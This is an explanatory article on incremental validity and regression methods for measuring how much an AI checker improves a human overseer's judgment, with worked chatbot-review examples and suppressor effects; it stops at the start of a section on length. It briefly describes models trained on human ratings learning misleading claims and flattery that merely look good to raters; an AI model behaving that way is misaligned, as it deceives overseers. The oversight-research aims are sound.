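# Measuring what an AI adds beyond its human overseer's own judgment

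## The question that accuracy leaves open

Incremental validity is the amount by which a new source of information improves a prediction beyond the sources already in use. The term comes from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, where researchers apply it to tests. For example, they might ask whether a personality questionnaire helps clinic staff who have already read a patient's file predict whether that patient will recover. The same question applies to an artificial intelligence (AI) that advises a person, because the AI may be accurate and still give that person no new information.

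*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a paper on how people supervise AI systems that carry out tasks, observes that developers largely judge these systems by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) argue that such measures of the AI working alone can mislead anyone who wants to use it as an aid, because a system can improve its score by getting better at things its user already knows. In one of their examples, an AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may help a novice a good deal but the expert hardly at all.

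### A reviewer and two checkers

Suppose a company runs a chatbot and employs a reviewer to decide whether the chatbot's answers are safe. The reviewer is the *overseer*, the person or panel who must judge a case and may receive an AI's help. The company also has a second AI, a checker, that reads each answer. The *AI signal* is whatever the checker reports, such as a verdict, a probability or a warning.

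To score either of them, the company needs to know the right answers. It takes 1,000 of the chatbot's answers and asks a panel of specialists to investigate each one at length. The panel's finding is the *criterion*. The company also records the reviewer's own verdict on every answer. These verdicts are the *human baseline*. The company records them before the reviewer sees any AI output, because once the reviewer has seen the checker's verdict, nobody can say for certain what the reviewer would have thought alone.

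The panel finds 300 answers unsafe and 700 safe. The reviewer flags 200 answers, of which 150 are unsafe and 50 are safe. The reviewer is therefore right about 150 unsafe answers and 650 safe ones, or 80% of the total.

Now suppose the company trained its checker on the reviewer's past verdicts, and the checker now reproduces the reviewer's verdict every time. The checker also scores 80%, but it adds nothing because it makes the same mistakes as the reviewer. Since their verdicts are identical, no way of combining them can be more accurate than the reviewer's verdicts alone. The company might save the reviewer's salary by using the checker instead, but the checker can't improve the reviewer's judgment. Even an AI that is right 90% of the time adds nothing if its overseer already knew everything it reports.

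A different checker detects only wrong drug doses, a danger the reviewer knows little about. It flags 100 answers, all of which the reviewer had passed as safe.

| | Unsafe answers | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags | 150 | 50 |
| Dose checker flags | 90 | 10 |
| Neither flags | 60 | 640 |
| Total | 300 | 700 |

Alone, the dose checker is right on 90 unsafe answers and 690 safe ones. That is 78%, slightly worse than the copy. But if the company treats an answer as unsafe whenever either the reviewer or the checker flags it, accuracy rises to 88%. (The numbers are invented, and kinder than life. A real checker would repeat some of the reviewer's catches.)

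### Correlation, variance and R²

Many of the outcomes psychologists care about come in degrees, so they usually use correlation rather than just counting right answers. Correlation, written *r*, is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two columns of figures follow a straight line. At 1 the two rise together exactly, at −1 one falls exactly as the other rises, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation. Variance measures how widely the figures in one column spread, and is the average of their squared distances from the column's average. R² is the share of the criterion's variance that a prediction accounts for. With one predictor and a straight-line prediction, R² equals *r* squared, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for 25% of the variance.

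In the chatbot example, an unsafe answer counts as 1 and a safe one as 0, so the average is 0.3. Someone who knew only that average would predict 0.3 for every answer, and the average squared error would be 0.21, which is the variance. Knowing the reviewer's verdicts allows a better prediction, because 75% of the answers the reviewer flagged were unsafe, compared with about 19% of those the reviewer passed. Predicting 0.75 for flagged answers and 0.19 for passed ones reduces the average squared error to about 0.16. This is a 24% reduction, so R² is 0.24.

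Adding the copying checker changes neither prediction, so R² stays at 0.24. Adding the dose checker splits the answers into three groups, in which 75%, 90% and about 9% are unsafe. The error drops to about 0.10 and R² rises to 0.52. This rise of 0.28 is the *increment*, the improvement from the new source. When predictors overlap or vary by degree, regression can measure the increment, though it takes more algebra.

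### Where the demand for an increment came from

*The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) traces the idea to the 1950s, when research on test validity was growing fast. In 1957, Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser suggested that a new test for personnel decisions should improve on the best assessment methods already available. Two years later Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, raised the more practical question of whether better prediction came with better services for the person tested, such as a more effective treatment than the clinic would otherwise have chosen.

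Lee Sechrest proposed the concept of incremental validity in 1963. Predicting better than chance is a low standard for a test, since the clinician already has other information. Sechrest therefore asked that a test for practical use at least improve on brief case histories, simple biographical data and brief interviews. He also thought it should add something to simpler and cheaper tests. In the chatbot example, the reviewer's unaided verdict corresponds to the case history, because the company already has it.

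In a 1973 textbook, Jerry Wiggins warned that the improvement a test adds at one base rate (how common the outcome is) may not hold at another, and may be too small to justify using the test. Anne Anastasi later made the same point about rare conditions, where even a valid test may add very little. In the example, 30% of the answers were unsafe. An AI checker that did well there could add far less on ordinary traffic where one answer in a thousand is unsafe.

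For a long time few researchers acted on any of this. When Howard Garb reviewed the field in 1984, he found only 32 studies that met his criteria, and many common measures had never been tested this way. Biographical data, neuropsychological tests and the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long personality questionnaire, all improved predictions of how well adults were functioning, at least in particular settings. The Rorschach inkblots gave inconsistent results. Clinicians who had the transcript of an interview gained nothing from also having the videotape, which is a little surprising because clinicians tend to value seeing a patient. According to Hunsley and Meyer, scores of studies have followed, and they have had the most effect in personnel selection, where the outcomes are clear and employers have money at stake.

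### What the scores add and what the judge gains

Some of these studies enter test scores into an equation, and others show them to a person. Hunsley and Meyer distinguish between the two, and the difference matters a great deal for AI.

In studies that use an equation, the researcher first predicts the criterion from the older information, then adds the new scores and checks whether the prediction improves. Marley Watkins and Joseph Glutting did this in 2000 with children's results on an intelligence test made up of several subtests. They first predicted achievement in reading and mathematics from each child's average level across the subtests. Adding how unevenly the child scored did not significantly improve the prediction, but then adding the shape of the profile did. This finding does not depend on any teacher or psychologist using the scores.

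Steven Schwartz and Timothy Wiedel, by contrast, studied the people making the judgments. In 1981 they gave six doctors in specialist training the case histories, physical examinations and medical tests of thirteen patients. In half of the cases the doctors also received the patient's MMPI profile and an automated interpretation of it, an early forerunner of today's AI advice. The doctors diagnosed significantly more accurately with the MMPI material than without it. Six doctors and thirteen patients are weak evidence for any general claim, but the study tests whether people judge better once they have the scores, which is the right thing to measure.

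Scores that improve an equation's predictions may not improve a judge's. A regression weights each piece of information as well as the data allow and applies the same weights every time, while people combine information less consistently. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, address the controversy over whether human judgment or a formula combines the same facts better. The narrower question here is whether a judge who has the scores does better than a judge who lacks them. A judge could gain from the scores and still predict less accurately than the formula. The cleanest way to test for a gain is to assign access to the scores at random. Lima, Stanley and colleagues (2005), in *The Incremental Validity of the MMPI-2*, used a design close to what Meehl had wanted in 1959, randomly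 assigning patients to groups to test whether a therapist's access to the questionnaire predicted better treatment outcomes.

The *available gain* is the improvement that the best possible combination of the human and AI judgments would give. The *realised gain* is the improvement that an assisted overseer, or a working rule for combining the judgments, actually obtains. With the dose checker, the available gain was 8 percentage points, from 80% to 88%. If the reviewer sees the checker's flags before judging but distrusts the tool and accepts only half of them, 45 correct and 5 false, accuracy reaches 84% and half the available gain is lost. If the reviewer instead accepts every flag but reads the remaining answers less carefully, and misses 100 unsafe ones that the reviewer used to catch, accuracy falls to 78%. That is below where it started, although the checker is as informative as before.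 Amin and colleagues express the realised gain as the value of the AI's new information minus a penalty for the way the person misuses it.

The gap can be large in practice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that on 952 test items, always choosing the better of the human and AI answers would have beaten the AI alone by 8.9 percentage points. The study's actual rule, which sent some items to people and the rest to the AI, gained 0.4 points. No actual rule could be expected to gain the full 8.9 points, since that would require always knowing which answer is right, but this one gained less than a twentieth of that.

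### Why oversight raises the question

People now supervise AI systems that may outperform them, and much of these systems' safety depends on that supervision. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, describe today's oversight as ultimately relying on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce what the raters prefer. If the raters can no longer tell good outputs from bad, developers train the model on their mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, warn that developers then risk rewarding answers that only look good, including misleading claims and flattery.

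One proposed remedy is to give the raters AI help of their own. Researchers call this scalable oversight or amplified oversight, two names for much the same work. It uses AI to extend people's ability to supervise AI, even where the AI surpasses them. Jain and colleagues explain that Rohin Shah and co-workers introduced the term "amplified oversight", in publications including *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), because "scalable" can also mean spreading oversight over a very large number of inputs. In some proposals, an AI critic points out flaws in another model's work. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Other methods break a hard task into pieces that a person can check.

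All of this depends on the AI adding something to the rater's own judgment. A critic that finds only the flaws the rater had already noticed adds nothing, like the copying checker, however high it scores. Breaking a task into pieces doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that existing methods assume a single person can judge each piece clearly and correctly, but some pieces are likely to remain hard enough for experts to disagree about. The paper still considers splitting useful as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, and it leaves open how often that is true of AI safety research.

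A very capable AI also makes it too easy for a reviewer to improve without using their own judgment. If the AI checker is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 80%, the reviewer can gain 15 percentage points over the human baseline by adopting every verdict the checker gives. But the reviewer is then no longer overseeing anything, and every error the checker makes goes uncorrected. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers measure gains from the better of the two sources, human or AI. On that measure, a reviewer who only repeats the checker's verdicts shows no gain.

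## Computing the increment with hierarchical regression

When the chatbot company had only yes-or-no verdicts, it could find the increment by sorting the answers into three groups and counting. Suppose instead that the panel, the reviewer and an AI separately rate the danger of each answer from 0 to 100. Hardly any two answers will get the same pair of scores from the reviewer and the AI, so the company has no groups to count and needs an equation. Psychologists normally use hierarchical regression, as Watkins and Glutting did with the children's test scores. In this method, the analyst enters the predictors in an order chosen beforehand.

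### Two equations and the difference between them

A regression finds the formula, among all those of a given form, whose predictions have the smallest average squared error. In the first step the analyst enters only the human baseline:

predicted danger = a + b × reviewer's score

Here a and b are numbers that the computer picks to fit the panel's ratings. The second step adds the AI signal:

predicted danger = a + b × reviewer's score + c × AI's score

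The computer calculates all three numbers from scratch, so b will usually change. Each equation has its own R², and the increment is the second R² minus the first.

Anyone who knows three correlations can calculate the same increment without the original data. Write Y for the criterion, H for the human baseline and A for the AI signal, so that rYA is the correlation between the criterion and the AI signal. Part of the AI's score usually just follows the reviewer's. The analyst can strip that part out by predicting the AI's score from the reviewer's and subtracting the prediction. What remains is the part of the AI signal that the human baseline cannot predict, and its correlation with the criterion is the *semipartial correlation*:

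semipartial correlation = (rYA − rYH·rAH) / √(1 − rAH²)

The numerator subtracts rYH·rAH, the correlation the AI's score would have with the criterion if the reviewer's score already contained everything useful in the AI's. The denominator adjusts for the smaller variation left in the AI's score after removing the part predictable from the reviewer's. The square of the result equals the rise in R². Because the formula needs only correlations, Hunsley and Meyer suggest that researchers publish the full correlation table so that others can calculate increments the original study didn't examine.

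A rise in R² may just be luck, because in any sample even a useless signal will agree with the criterion a little by accident. The F test compares the rise with the variation that the second equation leaves unexplained:

F = (rise in R²) ÷ [(1 − R² of the second equation) / (n − 3)]

Here n is the number of cases and 3 is the number of fitted values (a, b and c). If the AI adds nothing, F will usually be about 1 or less, and with 100 cases it will exceed 3.9 only about one time in twenty. Researchers conventionally call an F above that threshold statistically significant. Regression software often prints a test of whether c differs from zero instead, but UCLA's *multiple regression power analysis* explains that this is the same as testing the change in R² when c's predictor is added last. The test assumes that the cases are independent, so a hundred answers taken from five conversations provide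 much less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

### A less accurate AI that adds more

Suppose the company is choosing between two AIs, and the reviewer's scores correlate 0.50 with the panel's (R² = 0.25). AI 1's scores correlate 0.60 with the panel's, so it is a better judge than the reviewer. But they also correlate 0.70 with the reviewer's, perhaps because the developer trained AI 1 on ratings by similar people. AI 2's scores correlate 0.50 with the panel's and 0.10 with the reviewer's.

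For AI 1, the semipartial correlation is (0.60 − 0.50 × 0.70) / √(1 − 0.70²) = 0.25 / 0.714 = 0.35, and its square is 0.123. For AI 2, it is (0.50 − 0.50 × 0.10) / √(1 − 0.10²) = 0.45 / 0.995 = 0.452, and its square is 0.205. AI 2 therefore adds two-thirds more than AI 1, although it is less accurate. With 100 answers, F would be 18.9 for AI 1 and 36.4 for AI 2, so luck is an unlikely explanation for either increment.

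The analyst can divide each total into what only the AI explains, what only the reviewer explains, and what either could explain without the other.

| Share of the criterion's variance | Reviewer with AI 1 | Reviewer with AI 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI explains | 0.123 | 0.205 |
| Only the reviewer explains | 0.013 | 0.205 |
| Either could explain | 0.237 | 0.045 |
| Total R² | 0.373 | 0.455 |

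A company that wants to replace the reviewer should buy AI 1, which explains 36% of the variance by itself, compared with 25% for AI 2. A company that plans to keep the reviewer should buy AI 2, because it overlaps less with the reviewer's judgment. Likewise, in Amin and colleagues' theoretical model, overlap always lowers an AI's value to a person who uses it perfectly.

The increment is a better measure of an AI's contribution than the weight c. Course notes from Portland State University recommend using the change in R² to measure what a variable uniquely explains, and warn that the squared weight is not a very exact estimate. In the example, with all scores on a common scale, AI 1 has a weight of 0.49. The square of that weight is 0.24, nearly twice the true increment.

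Real AIs can differ in this way too. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) built two AIs to predict house prices in Ames, Iowa. One used six facts about each house, including two that the human participants saw only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", on scales they couldn't interpret. The other used only the four facts that participants could interpret. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data until the two were about equally accurate, each with an R² of 0.81. They then estimated that a perfect user could cut the average error of people's own guesses by 4.6% of the house price with the first AI, but by only 2.0% with the second. The design guaranteed some difference, so the experiment doesn't show how often such pairs occur in practice, but it does confirm that R² alone would not have distinguished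 these two.

### What the reviewer adds to the AI

The company may also want to know whether the reviewer still contributes anything. To test this, the analyst reverses the order and enters the AI first. AI 1 alone gives an R² of 0.36, and adding the reviewer raises it by 0.013. AI 2 alone gives 0.25, and adding the reviewer raises it by 0.205. The totals are the same as before, but the explained variance that the reviewer and the AI share now counts toward the AI, because hierarchical regression assigns it to whichever predictor the analyst enters first.

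So the same reviewer, with the same skill, is nearly redundant beside one AI and as valuable as the machine beside the other.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied the reverse question in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, using real decisions by emergency doctors. When a patient arrives with acute bleeding in the gut, the doctor must decide whether to admit them. Hospitals also have the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a points system based on nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers used the records of 3,617 patients at three hospitals. They counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or returned to hospital within 30 days.

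On accuracy, the doctors looked poor. They admitted 86% of the patients and were right 55% of the time. Simply admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, and a cutoff of 7 would have raised that to 79%. (The doctors did have their reasons. They missed only about 1% of the patients who needed to be in hospital, and the cutoff of 7 would have missed 27%.)

Alur and colleagues then paired patients whose nine facts were identical and calculated how swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would affect errors. If the doctors had no useful information beyond the nine facts, a swap should remove errors as often as it adds them. Among 1,000 pairs, swapping would have added errors in 42 and removed them in 2. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. With only 100 pairs, swapping would have added errors in 5 and removed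 them in 1, which fell slightly short of the usual standard of significance.

The doctors therefore had information that no algorithm could extract from those nine facts. They might have asked whether the patient was taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out. Unlike regression, a pairing test doesn't assume straight-line relationships, but it only detects an increment and doesn't measure its size. In 956 of the 1,000 pairs, the swap made no difference. I think this is strong evidence that the doctors add something but weak evidence that they add much, though how much they add depends on how bad each avoided error would have been.

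The method also has trouble when cases have many features, because close matches are then rare. The chatbot company could avoid this by pairing answers that the AI scored the same, and would then be testing what the reviewer adds to that particular AI. Alur and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not account for decisions that themselves change the outcome.

### Criteria that are simply right or wrong

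If the panel only declares each answer safe or unsafe, linear regression can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by predicting the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an answer is unsafe to the probability that it is safe. The analyst still enters the human baseline first and the AI signal second, but compares the two equations by their likelihood, the probability each assigns to the observed outcomes. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* treats the rise in likelihood as the most basic criterion of whether a new variable improves a model.

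The corresponding test is the likelihood ratio test, whose statistic is twice the rise in the log-likelihood. If a single added signal is useless, the statistic will exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For the dose checker and its 1,000 answers, it is about 298.

Many medical studies instead report the change in the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In the chatbot example, the AUC would be the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe answer gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen safe one. It runs from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, note that a statistically significant predictor may barely raise the AUC, especially if the older information already gives a high one.

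Testing an added predictor and testing the change in AUC can lead to different conclusions. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, describe a study of high-grade prostate cancer in which body mass index was a highly significant extra predictor (p = 0.001). Adding it raised the AUC only from 0.718 to 0.725, and this increase was not significant (p = 0.6). They then simulated samples of 500 patients. When the new predictor was modestly useful and unrelated to the old one, the likelihood ratio test detected it in about 60% of samples, while comparing AUCs detected it in fewer than 20%.

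In *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) replied that these simulations misused the AUC test, so they don't show that the AUC itself is a bad measure. That seems a fair complaint, and Vickers and colleagues also suspected that part of the problem came from fitting the equations and comparing the AUCs on the same patients. An analyst can address both sides' concerns by using the likelihood ratio to decide whether the AI adds anything, and the AUC only to describe how much. For the margin of error around the change in AUC, Enserro and Miller recommend a percentile bootstrap. The analyst redraws the sample many times from the original cases, recalculates the change each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

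### Rescaling the human judgment first

People often know more than the error in their scores would imply, because they use the scale badly. Suppose the reviewer's scores and the panel's have the same average and a variance of 1 each. With a correlation of 0.50, the reviewer's raw scores have an average squared error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.50 = 1.00, the same as the company would get by giving every answer the average score. The reviewer knows something, but the scores are too extreme. Moving each one halfway back towards the average reduces the error to 0.75.

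A program that only halved those distances would appear to cut the reviewer's error by a quarter without reading any answers. The same effect would make AI 1 look more useful than it is. If the company compared the reviewer's raw scores with the equation that includes AI 1, the error would fall from 1.00 to 0.63, but two-thirds of that improvement comes from rescaling the reviewer's scores.

The first step of hierarchical regression fits an intercept a and a slope b, which rescale the reviewer's scores as well as a straight line can. Researchers who skip that step and compare raw human judgments with a fitted combination can mistake the benefit of recalibration for a contribution from the AI. This mistake can be serious. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found a set of forecasts where recalibration alone cut the human error from 0.514 to 0.154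 and adding an AI left it at 0.154.

A straight line may not be enough for probabilities, so researchers often recalibrate them in log-odds. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) used this method to study what people learned from an AI. 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells were cancerous. They were very overconfident at the start. When a typical participant said 90%, the true chance was roughly two in three. They then practised with an AI that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were underconfident given its accuracy. Another saw more confident probabilities that matched its accuracy, and a third saw only its verdicts.

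When the participants later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated. To test whether this group had learned which cells were hard to classify, the researchers recalibrated everyone's judgments from before and after the practice. Recalibration undoes the effect of simply becoming less certain about everything, so any improvement that remains must come from treating individual cells differently. Very little improvement remained, and the cautious group had no visible advantage over the others. Its members had therefore not learned to tell the cells apart any better than the other groups had.

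Guo and colleagues apply the same precaution more generally. They train one model to predict the outcome from the human judgment alone and another to predict it from the human and AI judgments together, and compare the decisions each would support. Both models can fit curves, but they should be equally flexible. Otherwise the AI may get credit for a nonlinear relationship between the reviewer's judgment and the outcome.

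In the house-price experiment, the 421 participants revised their guesses after seeing the AIs' predictions, and their average error fell by 6.2% of the house price with the more informative AI and 6.0% with the other. Those gains are larger than the 4.6% and 2.0% expected for a perfect user. This may be because the perfect user started from recalibrated guesses and the participants started from raw ones, so some of what they gained was probably a better sense of what houses cost. Recalibration can't remove random noise from human ratings, and that noise also makes an AI look more useful than it is.

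### Choosing the order and checking on fresh cases

The research question should determine the order in which predictors enter the regression. By Sechrest's standard, the reviewer's judgments enter first, together with the output of any cheap tool the company already runs, such as a keyword filter.

Stepwise regression lets the computer choose the order, typically starting with whichever predictor correlates most strongly with the criterion in that sample. With AI 1, it would probably enter the AI first and then report that the reviewer adds 0.013. That figure is correct, but the company wants to know how much the AI adds to the reviewer. With AI 2, the two correlations are equal, so chance differences in the sample would decide which went first, and another thousand answers might reverse the order. Hunsley and Meyer accept stepwise selection only within a first block of background variables,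 such as a patient's age and education, where it doesn't matter which variable gets the credit. They also stress that an increment always depends on what the analyst entered earlier, so two studies with different first steps measure different things.

Even with the order settled, R² makes the second equation look better than it is. In the data used for fitting, R² never falls when the analyst adds a predictor, and even a column of random numbers will nearly always raise it. Suppose the company has only 50 answers and its AI rates each one on ten qualities, all worthless as predictors. Those ten ratings would raise R² by about 0.16 on average, which is more than AI 1's genuine increment. The F test can correct for the number of ratings, but not for a developer trying twenty versions of the AI and reporting the best.

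The remedy is to fit both equations on one set of answers and score them on another. If the company can't spare a separate set, it can use cross-validation, which divides the answers into, say, ten parts, fits the equations on nine, predicts the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been predicted. An increment measured this way can be negative, which means the company would have predicted better without the AI. A developer choosing among twenty versions should choose before using the final set.

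### How many cases, and how large a gain

Detecting a small increment takes a large sample. According to SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, part of a statistics program's manual, the F test's chance of detecting a real increment from a single added signal depends on the number of cases times the increment, divided by the share of variance that the full equation leaves unexplained. This quantity must reach about 7.85 for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% level, or slightly more in small samples.

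That takes about 43 answers for AI 1 and about two dozen for AI 2. If an AI added only 0.01 to the reviewer's 0.25, the company would need about 580 answers, and if it added 0.001, about 5,900. Showing that the reviewer adds 0.013 to AI 1 would take nearly 400 answers, about nine times as many as showing that AI 1 adds something to the reviewer. An evaluation that detects the AI's contribution may therefore be far too small to detect the reviewer's, and failing to detect it is not evidence that the reviewer is dispensable.

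With enough cases, however, almost any increment becomes statistically significant, so the company must still decide whether the gain is large enough to matter. Hunsley and Meyer knew of no agreed guidelines and proposed their own. Typical correlations in behavioural research are around 0.30, so they suggest that a second predictor should ideally have a semipartial correlation of 0.30, which adds 0.09 to R². By the third step, predictors overlap so much that 0.15 to 0.20 is reasonable. Both AIs in the example easily exceed these benchmarks, but the benchmarks reflect what psychologists usually find, and an unusually large increment may still not be useful.

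Hunsley and Meyer also suggest calculating how much of a predictor's own R² overlaps with the information already in use. For AI 1 this is 0.237 out of 0.36, or 66%, and for AI 2 it is 18%. The company might not mind so much overlap if AI 1 were almost free, but it might if every score required an hour of expensive computing.

Frank Schmidt and John Hunter went further in their 1998 review of personnel selection, arguing that a selection method's usefulness is directly proportional to its validity. Tests of general mental ability correlated 0.51 with job performance, and adding a sample of the applicant's work raised the combined correlation to 0.63. That is 24% higher, so Schmidt and Hunter concluded that the work sample made selection 24% more useful. By the same reasoning, AI 1 would improve the chatbot company's oversight by 22% and AI 2 by 35%.

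Hunsley and Meyer doubt that this carries over to clinics, and one of their reviewers objected that it leaves no reason to examine anything else that might affect a test's usefulness. The objection applies with more force to oversight. An employer who hires from the top of a ranked list may well gain in proportion to the correlation. But if the chatbot company withdraws only the most dangerous answers, and the AI only helps separate slightly risky answers from harmless ones, R² will go up but the company will withdraw the same answers as before.

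## Suppressor variables: signals that help without being accurate

AI 2 added more than AI 1 although it was less accurate. An AI signal can even improve a prediction when it has no accuracy at all, provided it tracks whatever leads the overseer astray. Psychologists call such a signal a *suppressor*, because it removes irrelevant variation from another predictor. According to Tzelgov and Henik (1991), in *Suppression situations in psychological research*, Paul Horst noticed the effect in 1941 and gave it that name. (He had a predecessor. Pandey and Elliott (2010), in *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research*, mention that Mendershausen described "clearing variates", which do the same job, in 1939.)

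The usual illustration comes from Horst's work on choosing pilots during the Second World War. Mechanical ability helps a trainee learn to fly, so the selectors gave candidates a written mechanical test. Verbal ability had almost no correlation with success in flight training, but it raised scores on the test because candidates had to read and understand the questions. If two candidates had the same mechanical score, the weaker reader probably had more mechanical ability, because reading skill had contributed less to that score. Subtracting part of the verbal score from the mechanical score therefore improved the prediction of success in training.

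### An AI with no accuracy

Suppose the chatbot company tries an AI that measures only how alarming an answer's wording is. Alarming wording is unrelated to real danger, so the AI's scores have a correlation of 0 with the panel's. But the wording sways the reviewer, whose scores correlate 0.50 with the AI's and, as before, 0.50 with the panel's.

Squaring each 0.50 gives 0.25. A quarter of the variance in the reviewer's scores therefore reflects danger, a quarter reflects wording, and the remaining half reflects other things. The company can subtract the part due to wording. Danger then accounts for one quarter out of the three that are left, so R² rises from 0.25 to 0.33. With all scores on a common scale, the regression equation is:

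predicted danger = 0.67 × reviewer's score − 0.33 × AI's score

The increment is 0.083, about two-thirds of what AI 1 added with a correlation of 0.60. For any AI that is uncorrelated with the criterion, Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, give the general formula:

R² = rYH² / (1 − rAH²)

The gain can be large. If only danger and wording affected the reviewer's scores, the AI's scores would have a correlation of 0.87 with them, and subtracting the AI's scores from the reviewer's would raise R² from 0.25 to 1.

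This works only if the company gives the AI's score a negative weight. If it averaged the two scores instead, R² would fall from 0.25 to 0.08. A reviewer who treated the AI's score as a danger warning would make much the same mistake.

Anyone who tested this AI only for accuracy would reject it. Pandey and Elliott warn that researchers often discard predictors that don't correlate with the outcome before trying them in combination with others.

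### Classical, negative and reciprocal suppression

Anthony Conger gave the modern definition in 1974. A variable is a suppressor if adding it to the regression increases another predictor's weight, whatever weight the suppressor itself receives. In the example, the reviewer's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

Pandey and Elliott also explain Tzelgov and Henik's distinction between absolute and relative suppression. In absolute suppression, adding a variable raises another predictor's weight above what it would be alone. In relative suppression, the weight rises only above its value at the previous step. Suppose the reviewer's weight is 0.50 alone, falls to 0.30 when the company adds a keyword filter, and rises to 0.40 when it adds an AI. The AI is then a relative suppressor but not an absolute one.

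In *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, Nickerson and Brown (2019) give exact conditions for the three kinds of absolute suppression with two predictors. They first reverse scales where necessary so that the predictors correlate positively with each other and the first correlates positively with the criterion. If the reviewer is the first predictor and the AI the second, the kind of suppression depends on the AI's own correlation with the criterion.

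In *classical* suppression this correlation is zero. In *reciprocal* suppression it is negative. In *negative* suppression it is positive, but smaller than the reviewer's correlation with the criterion multiplied by the reviewer's correlation with the AI. (If the AI is the more accurate of the two, the same condition applies with their roles exchanged, and the reviewer becomes the suppressor.)

The table shows what happens when the reviewer correlates 0.50 with the criterion and 0.60 with the AI.

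| AI's correlation with the criterion | Reviewer's weight | AI's weight | Rise in R² | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0.97 | −0.78 | 0.39 | Reciprocal |
| 0 | 0.78 | −0.47 | 0.14 | Classical |
| 0.20 | 0.59 | −0.16 | 0.02 | Negative |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | No increment |
| 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.14 | Ordinary overlap |

If a developer raised this AI's accuracy from a correlation of 0 to 0.30 without changing its correlation with the reviewer, the AI would no longer be of any value to the company. Its accuracy would have to reach 0.60 for it to be as useful as it was at 0.

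Negative suppression surprises people most, because one predictor gets a negative weight even though the two predictors and the outcome are all positively correlated. In *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur?*, the statistician Paul Allison (2022) admits that he first told a questioner it was impossible. It occurs when the predictors are highly correlated with each other but one is much more strongly correlated with the outcome. The predictor with the negative weight usually adds little. In Allison's example, the predictors correlate 0.40 and 0.20 with the outcome and 0.60 with each other, and adding the second raises R² by less than 0.003.

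When every variable is a yes or no, negative suppression becomes the strong form of Simpson's paradox, in which an association reverses once the analyst divides the cases into groups. Nickerson and Brown illustrate this with a well-known comparison of kidney-stone treatments. Overall, a keyhole procedure succeeded in 83% of patients and open surgery in 78%. But open surgery did better on both large stones (73% against 69%) and small ones (93% against 87%). Open surgery looked worse overall because surgeons had used it mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat.

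Reciprocal suppression can produce much larger gains. Suppose the reviewer and an AI each correlate 0.40 with the criterion and −0.30 with each other. (Reversing the AI's scale puts this in Nickerson and Brown's form.) Each alone has an R² of 0.16. Together they would have an R² of 0.32 if they were uncorrelated, but the negative correlation raises it to 0.46, because each score contains irrelevant variation that the other helps cancel.

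### Negatively correlated signals and negatively correlated errors

A negative correlation between two signals is not the same as a negative correlation between their errors. Here a source's error means the part of its score that the criterion cannot predict. The correlation between the errors is:

error correlation = (rAH − rYH·rYA) / √((1 − rYH²)(1 − rYA²))

In the reciprocal example, the correlation between the two sources' errors is (−0.30 − 0.16) / 0.84, or −0.55. Errors can also cancel without suppression. If a reviewer and an AI each correlate 0.80 with the criterion and 0.50 with each other, their scores tend to agree because both follow the actual danger, but their errors have a correlation of −0.39 and tend to cancel. Combining them raises R² from 0.64 to 0.85. This large gain involves no suppression, since each source's weight falls from 0.80 to 0.53.

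If both sources are positively correlated with the criterion, a negative correlation between their signals implies a negative correlation between their errors, but the reverse does not hold. Two good judges cannot have negatively correlated signals. If each correlates 0.80 with the criterion, they must correlate at least 0.28 with each other. A company that looked for an AI whose scores correlated negatively with its reviewer's would end up with a poor AI, unless the reviewer was poor. It should compare their errors instead, and rely on a negative correlation between those only if it persists once the AI is in use.

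The wording AI has no accuracy, so its whole score counts as error, and that error has a correlation of +0.58 with the reviewer's error. The company benefits because it can subtract the error that the AI and the reviewer share. Reversing the AI's scale would change the correlation to −0.58 without changing the prediction, so when a signal has no accuracy, only the size of the error correlation matters, not its sign.

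### Length and style as suppressors

In AI oversight, a suppressor would measure something that misleads raters but has no bearing on whether an answer is correct. Fluency and flattery are plausible candidates, but most of the research has been on length.

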